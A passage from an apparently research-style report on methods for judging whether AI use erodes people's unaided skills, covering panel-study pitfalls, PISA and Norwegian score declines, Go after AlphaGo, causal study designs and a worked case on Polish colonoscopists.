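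Panels have three problems of their own, and the German study had to deal with each. The first is that taking a test is practice for the next one. Hanushek and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain their results, because years had passed between tests, most people got different questions and nobody learned their first score. But average scores rose by only 0.05 SD in literacy and 0.02 SD in numeracy, so even a little practice could matter. Tatel's remedy is to add a group that takes only the later test. If that group is a fresh sample of the current population, it also includes the newcomers whom a panel would miss.

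Drop-out is harder to fix. Only 61% of the 5,379 people who took the first test came back for the second, and they had scored slightly better on the first than those who didn't return. An earlier Swedish study retested just 622 of 3,038 people. Hanushek and colleagues gave more weight to returners from groups that seldom came back. For example, if half of those without a degree returned, each would count as two people. The weights removed the difference in first scores, but they cannot correct for differences in how people's skills changed afterwards. If the 61% who returned had lost 0.1 SD and the rest had lost 0.3 SD, the true average loss would be about 0.18 SD, and no weighting based on the first test would reveal it.

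Luck in test scores causes regression to the mean. A score reflects both skill and chance, such as a good night's sleep or a lucky guess. People with very high first scores tend to have been lucky, so they do a little worse the second time even if their skill is unchanged, and people with very low scores do better. Hanushek and colleagues corrected each person's change as follows:

corrected change = (second score − first score) + (1 − r) × (first score − average first score),

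where r is the correlation between the two tests. If r is 0.8, someone who starts 1 SD above the average should score about 0.8 SD above it the next time. The raw change is −0.2 SD, the correction adds 0.2, and the result is zero.

Regression to the mean can distort studies of how AI affects skill. If a firm gave an AI system to its top scorers, and the correlation between their first and second test scores was 0.8, those who started 1 SD above the average would seem to lose 0.2 SD even if the AI had no effect. If the firm gave the system to its weakest staff instead, they would seem to improve.

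### Does using a skill preserve it?

Hanushek and colleagues also asked whether people who use a skill keep it. At the first test, participants reported how often they did six reading activities and six involving numbers, at work and at home. Among employed people, those who used a skill more than the median did not decline in it on average at any age up to 65, while those who used it less began to decline in their mid-thirties. Doing all the activities at least monthly, rather than none, was associated with a more favorable change in skill, by about 0.1 SD a year. Among white-collar workers over 40, only the frequent users improved.

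The researchers say the link is not necessarily causal. They recorded use before the change in skill, so the change cannot have caused the use, but people who read a lot may also differ in health, jobs or interests. The data also predate generative AI by years. One of the six number activities was "use a calculator", so the measure mixes practice with handing work to a machine.

Another problem is that the correction is meant for people selected by their first score, and frequent readers were selected by their reading habits. Across hundreds of such readers, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, so if their skill stayed the same, their average score should too. The formula would still show a gain, because as a group they started above the average.

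Use correlated with scores at 0.36 for reading and 0.40 for numeracy, so the half of the sample that used a skill more scored about 0.6 SD higher than the other half. If r is 0.8, the correction would make the two halves appear to diverge by roughly 0.12 SD over three and a half years, or about 0.03 SD a year, even if nobody's skill changed. That is a large part of any plausible difference between their rates of change, since the 0.1 SD a year quoted above is the difference between people who do everything and people who do nothing.

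The study's results depend heavily on this correction. Without it, frequent users lose numeracy after 40 and infrequent users decline much less. Hanushek and colleagues treat these uncorrected figures as distorted. If luck does cancel out within each group, though, they are closer to the truth, and the case for "use it or lose it" is weaker than it looks. Testing everyone twice at the start, a few weeks apart, would help settle this by showing how much scores move by chance alone.

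### Declines that began before generative AI

Several long series turned downwards before anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

| Series | People tested | When scores began to fall | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian conscripts | Men aged about 18 or 19 | Men born after 1975, tested from the mid-1990s | Men born in 1991 |
| PISA science | 15-year-olds | After 2009 | 2025 |
| PISA reading | 15-year-olds | After 2012 | 2025 |
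| PISA mathematics | 15-year-olds | After 2018 | 2025 |
| Adult literacy, in 11 countries and economies | People aged 16 to 65 | Between the first cycle (2011–17) and the second | 2022–23 |

The 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment, is the only round to have tested people who had lived with generative AI for any length of time. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part. Each round tests a new group of 15-year-olds, so a fall in scores means that later year groups reached 15 knowing less or tried less hard on the test. It cannot mean that people have forgotten a skill.

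The OECD reports that between 2015 and 2025 its members' average score fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, and only modestly in science. When it announced the results, the OECD (2026) equated the fall in reading with about one and a half years of learning. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* warns against converting scores this way because students learn at different speeds in different countries. It estimates that a year of schooling adds about 34 points in reading in Scotland and 11 in Serbia, so a fall of 28 points would equal about ten months of schooling in Scotland and two and a half years in Serbia.

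About half of the fall in reading, 14 points, came between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots spread. Reading had been falling by about 2 points a year from 2015 to 2022, so the earlier trend would have predicted a fall of only 6 points. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in its member countries now use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. AI may have made the decline steeper, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

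The same calculation for mathematics shows that this reasoning is fragile, because the result depends on the starting year. Scores fell by about 13 points between 2015 and 2022 and by 9 more by 2025. A trend that starts in 2015 predicts a further fall of only 5 or 6 points, so the actual fall looks larger than expected. But scores were roughly flat until 2018, so nearly all of the 13-point fall came in the next four years. A trend that starts in 2018 predicts a fall of about 10 points, which leaves no extra decline to attribute to AI. Science scores did not change significantly between 2022 and 2025, although students can use chatbots for science homework too.

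Students may also have tried less hard. The OECD found that the share of "hasty readers", who answered simple reading items quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, although the report's summary gives 9%. Students reached more of the questions, did worse towards the end of the test and reported less effort than students in earlier rounds. Between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots were widespread, success fell most on tasks that required careful reading and evaluation, and least on those that required finding a single piece of information. The OECD also points to the pandemic, absence from school, disruption in class and changing reading habits, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

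K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that PISA is moving from a three-year to a four-year cycle, so the next results will cover students tested in 2029. By then AI will have changed a great deal, and it will be hard to tell from a single new data point which change mattered. National exams and school records come out every year and could help fill the gap if the assessments were supervised and their difficulty stayed the same.

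### Brothers and the falling Norwegian scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found this trend had reversed in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

Norway has some of the best records, because its armed forces test nearly all young men. The magazine Reason reports that the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then dropped to 99.4 for those born in 1989. These figures cover only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents, so immigration cannot explain the fall.

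Another possible explanation for the fall in Norwegian IQ scores was that lower-scoring families had begun to have more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) and explain the test in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). They compared brothers with the same mother and father. If the mix of families had caused the fall, brothers born in different years would have scored about the same as each other. Instead, brothers' scores showed both the rise and the fall. Later-born children tend to score slightly lower than their older siblings, but this is true in every decade, so it could not produce a rise followed by a fall.

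Something in these men's surroundings must therefore have changed, but Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their data do not show what. Comparing brothers removes differences between families, but it does not separate the effects of schools, television and computers.

What the test measures may also have changed. Norway has used the same questions since 1954, so scores from different years need no linking, but the questions can become dated. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined whether the test's three parts measured general ability in the same way over time. They found that the fall in scores came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning, and reflected these specific abilities rather than general ability. A word that was common in 1954 may now be rare, so a young man can miss it without being any worse at reasoning.

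Storsve and colleagues, cited in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, blame the decline in test scores on outdated vocabulary and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. Outdated words are a fault in the test, but if people calculate less well because a device does it for them, their unaided capability has fallen. The review adds that a fault in the test does not rule out a real decline.

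A test's format can change even when its questions stay the same. According to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*, the mathematics part became multiple-choice around 1980, and the scoring norm changed for men born from 1961 onwards. Both changes came at about the start of the series that Bratsberg and Rogeberg used, so they cannot explain a turn in scores among men born 13 years later. Anyone extending the series back to the 1950s would have to allow for them.

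These older declines make it harder to judge AI's effect on later scores. If scores keep falling, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. If they level off, AI may have done no harm, or it may have prevented a recovery. Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison with people less exposed to AI, using the designs in the next section.

### Seventy years of Go

Professional play in the board game Go provides a nearly ideal record of skill over time. Archives hold decades of players' moves, the rules have barely changed, and players have to think for themselves during tournament games. Researchers can also score every game with the same program, so the standard doesn't change over the years.

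In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a Go program stronger than any human estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the difference, the better the decision.

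Go players began to make significantly better decisions after programs overtook them. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and similar programs soon became available for training. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely linked with good decisions than before.

The improvement is in unaided capability, measured against a baseline of more than six decades of earlier play. AI could do little of the players' work, because professionals use the programs to prepare and to study their mistakes but have to find their moves alone in competition. Accountants whose software files their reports don't face a similar test of what they can do unaided.

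The program that scores the moves is the same kind that players now learn from, so a player who has memorised the openings it rates highly will score well on them without necessarily judging unfamiliar positions any better. Scoring only positions that had never occurred before would help to separate memorisation from better judgement. Younger players have also replaced older ones since 2016, and researchers can check how much of the gain came from this because the archive records who made each move. They can follow the same players from before 2016 to after it, as in a panel study, and compare newcomers with those of earlier decades.

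Few occupations keep records this complete, and most of the records that do exist, such as software archives, no longer show unaided work. Even in Go, games played online from home should be analyzed separately, because players could have consulted a program undetected.

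## How to tell whether AI, or one AI system, caused a decline

A long record of unaided scores can show that people got worse and roughly when. Blaming AI also requires a comparison with the counterfactual. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define this comparison for people who make one decision after another, such as doctors reading scans. What they call the skilling effect at time t is

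λ(t) = S(AI until t, then none) − S(never any AI),

where each S is the average score at time t after that history. A negative value means that people are worse on their own than they would have been without AI, and a positive value means that they are better. Every design has to find a substitute for the second S, such as other people's scores or the same people's earlier ones. Most trials don't try. Of 274 randomised trials of decision aids that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people change as they get used to the aid.

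The table ranks the common designs from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Assumption | Check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of access | Only chance separates the groups | Compare baseline scores, and logged AI use in both groups | Controls use AI anyway, or drop out |
| Staggered roll-out, comparing early and late sites | Without AI, scores at both would have changed by the same amount | Compare their trends before the roll-out | Sites that were already changing adopt first |
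| Before, during and after, with removal | Nothing else came and went on the same dates | Remove the AI on different dates at different sites | A permanent loss looks like an unrelated decline |
| Dose-response | Heavy and light users would react alike to the same amount of AI | See whether baseline scores predict later use | Weaker people use AI more |
| Simple before-after | Nothing else that affects scores changed | Look for the same change where nobody had AI | AI gets the blame for other changes |

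### Random assignment

Random assignment spreads ability, motivation and traits that nobody thought to measure about evenly between groups. But it is hard to keep people in their groups long enough for a skill to fade. Most trials have lasted hours or weeks, though a few have run longer. Fan cites one in which students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points below the control group on a surprise test 45 days later.

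*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved the drafting of practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers beat the control group. Junior lawyers did no better than the control group on average, but their scores were more often either poor or good. The researchers took this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, a difference that would not show up in an average.

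People don't always follow their assignment. Suppose 60% of the staff given access to an AI system use it, 20% of the control group also use one, and the group with access scores 2 points lower on a later unaided test. Access raised use by 40 percentage points, so the loss among people who used AI because of the assignment is 2 / 0.4, or 5 points. This calculation is valid only if access affects skill through use alone, which would not be true if managers also sent the group with access on fewer training courses.

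Trials that measure decline also have to randomly assign people, rather than tasks, to AI or no AI. When each task is randomized, as in METR's experiments with programmers, the same person works both with and without AI, so any skill that person loses also lowers the AI-free results used for comparison.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures the skilling effect directly. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, some get it at randomly chosen dates and others lose it at randomly chosen dates. At each date, the researcher compares people who have just lost the AI with people who have not yet had it. The design is weak when the sample is small. Five periods give ten possible schedules, so if 20 people are spread evenly across them, each estimate depends on two people who have just lost the AI. Their first score after removal reflects surprise as well as skill, but they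 continue without AI, so later scores could show whether they recover. The design assumes that the system doesn't change during the trial, which excludes many language models.

### Staggered roll-out and difference-in-differences

Organisations often introduce a system one site at a time, so the sites still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose randomising the order. Every team would eventually get the tool, and would take an unaided test before the roll-out and more during it. The researchers would randomise whole clusters of teams, because neighbouring teams influence each other, and would randomly give some teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items is too imprecise to detect the loss they expect in one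 period, so the study would need longer tests, repeated tests or pooled results.

If managers choose the order, the usual method is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular research design of its kind. The formula is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where A is the average score at sites that adopted the AI, C is the average at sites that did not, and 0 and 1 are the dates before and after adoption. In this invented example, a bank tests its loan officers without AI.

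| Branches | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the AI | 78 | 70 | −8 |
| Still without it | 75 | 69 | −6 |

Performance fell by 8 points at the branches with AI and by 6 points at those without it, so the effect of AI is −8 − (−6), or −2 points. The 6-point fall common to both groups had another cause, perhaps a change in lending rules, and looking only at the branches with AI would wrongly attribute it to AI.

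A small difference between two large changes is hard to measure. With 100 officers in each group, a standard deviation of 10 points and different people tested at each date, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.9. If the same people take both tests and their scores correlate at 0.8, the interval narrows to a loss of 0.2 to 3.8 points. Both intervals would be wider if officers in the same branch tend to improve or decline together.

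Difference-in-differences depends on parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines this to mean that, without the treatment, the average change would be the same in both groups. The baseline should also be measured before the AI is announced, in case staff stop practising in anticipation.

Earlier tests help to check parallel trends. Suppose the bank had also tested its officers two years before the first date in the table, when the branches that later got the AI averaged 80 and the others 75. The gap between the groups would then have shrunk from 5 points to 3 before the AI arrived, and to 1 afterwards. The standard formula assumes that the gap would have stayed at 3 without the AI. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a method that instead projects the gap's earlier trend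 forward, which here would put the AI's effect at zero. The bank can't observe which assumption is right, but a longer series of earlier tests would make one of them more plausible.

Attribution is also easier if sites adopt AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their skill. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of hiring, uses procurement cycles that firms had fixed in advance. A firm due to buy software when a new tool appears may adopt it sooner than a similar firm that bought last year. In *When Less Is More* (2026), a firm lowered its target for staff use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, and branches made the change at different times. The branches that switched started with similar staff and AI use to those that never did. The study measured AI use and sales, but a firm that also tested staff without AI could use such a change to learn how the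 amount of AI use affects skill.

Sites that already have the AI are poor comparisons for later adopters, as *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) explains. Suppose the AI lowers people's scores by 2 points in every year of use. In the year when one site loses its first 2 points, a site that adopted earlier loses another 2, so comparing their changes gives an estimated effect of zero. A common type of regression includes such comparisons automatically, so the analyst should use only sites still without the AI as controls.

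### A difference-in-differences study of students

Rismanchian and colleagues applied the method to types of problem rather than groups of people, treating word problems as exposed to AI and graph problems as the comparison. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems during ordinary study fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. Grade 5 students (about age ten) showed no detectable change.

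The researchers checked this result in several ways. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the earlier trend cannot explain why they later sped up. Moving the assumed starting date by up to three quarters didn't change the direction of the results. They also randomly relabelled the problems 1,000 times as easy or hard to hand to AI, and almost never got effects as large.

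Rismanchian and colleagues' evidence that students learned less is weaker. It is a 25% fall in the odds of a right answer on supervised retention questions. Those data begin in the third quarter of 2020, so the whole "before" period overlaps with the pandemic. A decline in reading, such as the one PISA found among 15-year-olds, would also hurt word problems more than graph problems. The researchers argue that only AI use fits all their results, including the rise in scores on unsupervised tests. But copying answers could have caused that rise, and weaker reading could have caused the supervised fall. The researchers did not observe who used AI, so they cannot link any student's use to that student's later score. Four of the five work for the company that owns the platform.

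### Removal, dose and before-after comparisons

If unaided scores average 80 before the AI arrives, 74 after a year with it and 79 six months after its removal, any other explanation has to involve something that came and went on the same dates. Removing the AI is less informative if scores stay at 74, because a permanent loss caused by the AI would then look the same as an unrelated decline. Scores can also recover for reasons unrelated to the removal. If managers withdraw the AI because of one alarmingly low score, the next score will probably be higher anyway because of regression to the mean.

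Gan and Gan note that system changes and difficult tasks may cause both an accidental loss of AI access and poor performance during it, so an outage can make people look less skilled than they are.

A dose-response study tests whether people who use AI more lose more skill. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed a dose-response curve as one sign that an association is causal, and noted that deaths from lung cancer rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked. But people choose how much AI to use, and those who already struggle may use more, as probably happens with satellite navigation.

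Comparing changes rather than levels of skill does not fully solve this. Suppose people who use AI for two hours a week lose 1 point and those who use it for ten hours lose 5. Each extra hour then appears to lower scores by half a point. But if the heavy users are mostly recent recruits, who would have lost 4 points even at two hours a week, the extra eight hours lowered their scores by only 1 point, or an eighth of a point per hour. Callaway and colleagues show that ruling this out requires an assumption they call "strong" parallel trends. Scores from before people used AI can't be used to test this assumption, because they show how people changed without AI, not how they would have reacted to different amounts of it.

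Yao's study of programmers suggests that the same amount of AI use can be linked to worse performance in one group and better performance in another. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online platform for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and inferred AI-style practice when people's submissions showed them solving more problems at the first attempt, with fewer tries and fewer quick fixes. Among most users, those whose pattern was 1 SD stronger after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. In one such contest, those who had started in the AI era and shifted further towards the pattern belonged to teams with higher scores, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

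Yao suggests that people who practise with AI qualify for the elite contests, while those who have it solve the practice problems for them do not. But a strong programmer also solves problems at the first attempt, so the pattern may partly reflect ability. Codeforces ratings also compare users with each other, so they would not show a decline if everyone became worse by the same amount.

Researchers without usage data sometimes use an index of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that these indices measure potential rather than adoption, and calls for data on actual use covering the years before and after AI arrived.

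Researchers can study dose better by changing how much people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants asked for help more often when each request cost less. If a researcher sets the price at random, the resulting differences in use don't come from ability, but the findings apply only to people whose use depends on the price.

### Rival causes

A simple before-after comparison, like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, attributes to AI everything else that changed between the two dates.

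| Rival cause | How it can imitate a loss caused by AI | How to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | People who trained in 2020–21 missed practice and started work as chatbots spread | Compare trainees of the same years at sites without AI |
| Ageing | The same staff are several years older at the second test | Compare with people of the same ages without AI |
| Staff turnover | Experienced people leave and beginners replace them | Follow the same people, and test newcomers separately |
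| Changed case mix | People receive harder cases than before | Reweight results to the old mix, or use a fixed test |
| Changed job duties | People practise the old task less because their job has moved on | Record how often each person does the task, and why |
| Other technology | A new records system or screen arrives with the AI | Find sites that received only one of the two |

Changes in case mix deserve attention because AI often causes them. Suppose claims handlers get 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, and 70% of their cases are easy. Their overall accuracy is 81%. If an AI system then takes over most of the easy cases, and only 30% of the handlers' remaining cases are easy, their accuracy falls to 69% even though nobody has lost any skill. Applying the old mix to the new success rates, which are still 90% and 60%, gives 81% again.

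Turnover can also be an effect of AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* models workers as preferring jobs that build valuable skills, so a firm that leaves most of the work to AI may lose its ablest people to a rival. The firm's average skill then falls because of AI, even if no individual gets worse. Adjusting for turnover removes this effect, which is right when measuring whether individuals lost skill but wrong when measuring whether the firm did.

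Duties may change before AI arrives, and the people whose jobs were already changing may be the ones who take it up. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, tries to separate this possibility from AI's effect. A firm can check for it by comparing how the duties of future users and non-users were changing before the AI arrived.

### Why comparison groups are vanishing

All the stronger designs need people who do not use AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. In late 2025, 21% of US workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Many occupations therefore still had plenty of non-users, but fields such as programming had far fewer.

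As most people in a field adopt AI, the remaining non-users become an unusual group. They may be close to retirement, work with secret data or take special pride in doing things themselves, so their skills might have changed differently even without AI. A comparison between users and non-users that was fair in 2023 can therefore become misleading a few years later, even if the method stays the same.

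Users also affect non-users. A lawyer who never opens a chatbot may still work from a colleague's AI-written summary, and a junior may get less practice because seniors now give routine drafting to the AI. If AI lowers users' scores by 6 points and their non-using colleagues' scores by 2, comparing the two groups will show a loss of only 4. Non-users can also learn from better AI-assisted work around them, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Comparing whole sites that have little contact with each other reduces the problem.

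Volunteers for a comparison group can become hard to find too, as METR learned when some programmers declined to join its second experiment. One of the 57 who did join compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR has considered assigning each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

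Comparing types of task, as Rismanchian and colleagues did, doesn't require non-users, but this comparison is also becoming less reliable. They warn that AI systems that can read images and operate a browser will increasingly handle the graph problems that served as their control.

Organisations that still have non-users can keep a comparison group by delaying AI access for a randomly chosen part of the staff until a fixed date. A short wait is easier to accept than a permanent ban. Where everyone already has AI, the remaining option is to compare heavier and lighter users, which requires the same assumptions as a dose-response study.

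### One system's share of the loss

Evidence that AI caused a decline doesn't show which AI system caused it. Someone may use an employer's assistant at work, a different chatbot at home and a third system inside a search engine, and all three change within months. Yao found that programmers' practice shifted over the years in which GitHub Copilot (2021) and ChatGPT (2022) came out, but that the shift did not clearly coincide with either release.

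How much of a decline one system caused also depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a group would average 80 points with no AI, 74 with system X alone, 76 with system Y alone and 72 with both. The total loss is 8 points. X accounts for 6 of them compared with no AI, but only 4 if people would have used Y anyway. By the same comparisons, Y accounts for 4 or 2. The larger figures add up to 10 and the smaller ones to 6, so neither pair matches the total loss. Averaging each system's two figures gives X 5 points and Y 3, which add up to 8, but this is a convention for dividing the loss and does not predict what would happen if either system disappeared. A regulator deciding whether to restrict X needs to know what people would use instead. If they would all move to a system that does the same damage, restricting X would not reduce the loss.

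Usage logs can show which system a person used, when, how often and for what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used logs to date programmers' adoption of AI, because labels on individual pieces of code could miss or misattribute AI help. But an employer's logs do not cover personal accounts, and any log has to be linked to unaided tests, as in Fan's plan for students.

Any program that sorts logged conversations by type also needs checking against human judgement. In Fan's pilot, which sorted job tasks by the kind of thinking they require, two people who read the full descriptions agreed well (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A rule based on the first verb matched their judgements only moderately (0.49).

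Randomly assigning people to different tools is the most direct way to compare products. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial that gave students a tutoring chatbot called Iris, ChatGPT or no AI, and analysed 275 of them. Both AI groups did better on the exercise itself. On a supervised test without AI, the Iris group gained 0.07 SD less than the control group, and the ChatGPT group gained 0.01 SD less. With about 90 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more between the tools, so it doesn't show that they are equivalent. In another trial they summarise, three different AI arms all had small, statistically insignificant effects on an unaided physics exam.

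Random assignment also balances the groups' use of AI at home when the trial starts. Participants who dislike their assigned tool can still use another one at home, so researchers need to ask about this throughout the trial. AI products change quickly, so a trial that compares two of them may test versions that no longer exist when its results are published.

Varying the interface while keeping the same underlying model should give a longer-lasting answer. The Turkish school experiment did this by comparing chatbots that gave answers with chatbots that gave hints. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided, unrestricted and no use of a language model in an undergraduate statistics course. On the last quiz without AI, the guided group scored 16 points more than the unrestricted group (confidence interval about −0.4 to 33) and 23 points more than the group with no AI (5 to 39). The researchers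 call the pattern exploratory, and on the final exam the intervals for both comparisons included zero.

These results suggest that it may be easier to attribute a decline to a way of using AI than to a particular product. Someone can ask any chatbot for finished answers, and can keep doing so across several versions and brands. Researchers can also look for this habit in different companies' logs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, later unaided skill was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help.

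Fan suggests testing the effect of how people use AI by changing their behaviour within one interface, for instance by prompting a random half of users to attempt each problem before asking for help. The researchers would then check in the logs that behaviour differed among users of that interface. If their classification of behaviour merely matched which interface people had, they would be measuring the effect of the product again.

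### What providers would have to disclose

Outside researchers cannot isolate one system's effect without information that only its provider has. They need to know when each account moved to a new version, and when the provider changed any defaults or hidden instructions that determine whether the system gives answers or hints. The version number alone is not enough, because a provider can make the same model much more or less likely to give a solution.

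Providers could also say which changes reached a random subset of users first, and let researchers invite those users, and a matching group who don't yet have the change, to take an unaided test. Online companies have run such experiments for other purposes. Wang and Baiocchi cite a 2015 study that started showing ads to people at different times to measure how their responses changed with exposure.

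Researchers can't study combinations of tools using one company's data. People would need to be able to export their usage records from every system they use, in a common format, and give them to a researcher who also has their test scores. The records would need to include the time, the version and the type of help, but not necessarily the text of the conversation. As with Greengrass's baselines for doctors, taking part should be voluntary, and those who grade or discipline participants should not have access to the data. Otherwise, participants might move their AI use to accounts that nobody logs.

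## A worked case: colonoscopists before, during and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are among the few professionals whose unaided work researchers have measured both before and after AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the lining of the bowel while pulling out a camera. The procedure suits this kind of study because a laboratory examines whatever the doctor removes, and many clinics already record the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Clinics can now buy AI systems that analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. Studies in Poland, Norway and Japan have examined how well doctors perform without AI after working with it, and only the Polish study found a decline.

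### Poland: a fall within three months

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported the fall in detection discussed earlier. They followed 19 doctors at four clinics, who averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the clinics began using Olympus's ENDO-AID system as part of a trial. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors kept working both with and without AI.

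The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. They then compared examinations done without AI over the next few months with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio is 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

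The decline was very uneven. At the clinic with the highest rate before AI, the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the clinic with the lowest it fell from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women account for about two thirds of the total fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why rates fell most at the clinics that started highest. But good and bad luck should even out across all four clinics, so regression to the mean doesn't easily explain the overall fall.

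On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). This was 3 percentage points higher than on days without AI (confidence interval −1.5 to 7.5) and 3 points lower than before AI was introduced, and chance could explain either difference. Across both kinds of day, the clinics' detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI to 24.0% afterwards. A manager who compared only AI days with AI-free days would have missed this fall and concluded that the system helped.

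Budzyń and colleagues conclude from this that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. The trials compare examinations with and without AI, so the difference would grow if using AI made doctors worse at examinations without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

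The doctors' detection rate on AI days was also lower than before the AI was introduced. If they had only come to depend on the AI's box, that rate should have been at least as high as before, so something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have started to examine less of the bowel with the camera, which would lower detection even with the AI, because it can mark only what is on the screen.

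### What else changed in Poland

The study included no clinics without AI, so it can't show what would have happened anyway. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics introduced AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths, and that clinics often reorganise their work when they bring in new technology. Even two or three clinics without AI would have helped to separate the effect of the suspension from that of the AI, because they would have gone through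 the same suspension.

The patients changed as well. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, and the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should raise it because men have more adenomas. These effects roughly cancel out, and adjusting for them moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. A change in patients could explain the fall in detection only if the patients also differed in ways the model left out. That is possible, because the records lack a reason for the examination for 35% of patients before and 40% after.

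The later period had 587 more examinations than the earlier one, which is about 42% of the later total. If the detection rate among the usual patients was still 28.4%, the rate among the extra patients would have to be about 14% to bring the average down to 22.4%. That is possible, since it is roughly the rate among patients under 60 in this study. But the model already adjusted for age, so the extra patients would have to be unusually healthy for their age.

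Part of the increase in examinations may be an artefact of how patients were included in the analysis, which Zhou notes the paper does not describe in detail. The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the earlier period, which are surprisingly similar numbers if each clinic reported every examination it did in three months. If the researchers stopped at about 200 per clinic, the true increase was smaller, and the new patients and extra workload explain less of the fall.

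Budzyń and colleagues argue that the changes in patients should have raised detection, because the later group included more men and more people under sedation. They are right about the men, but in their own data detection was almost the same with sedation (25.9%) as without it (25.1%). They also don't mention in this argument that the later patients were younger.

The clinics also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. At the 1.5 points per minute found among the 107 doctors mentioned earlier, the clinics' doctors would have had to cut their inspections by four minutes to lose 6 points. Inspections typically last around ten minutes, so hurrying could have contributed to the fall but probably did not cause all of it.

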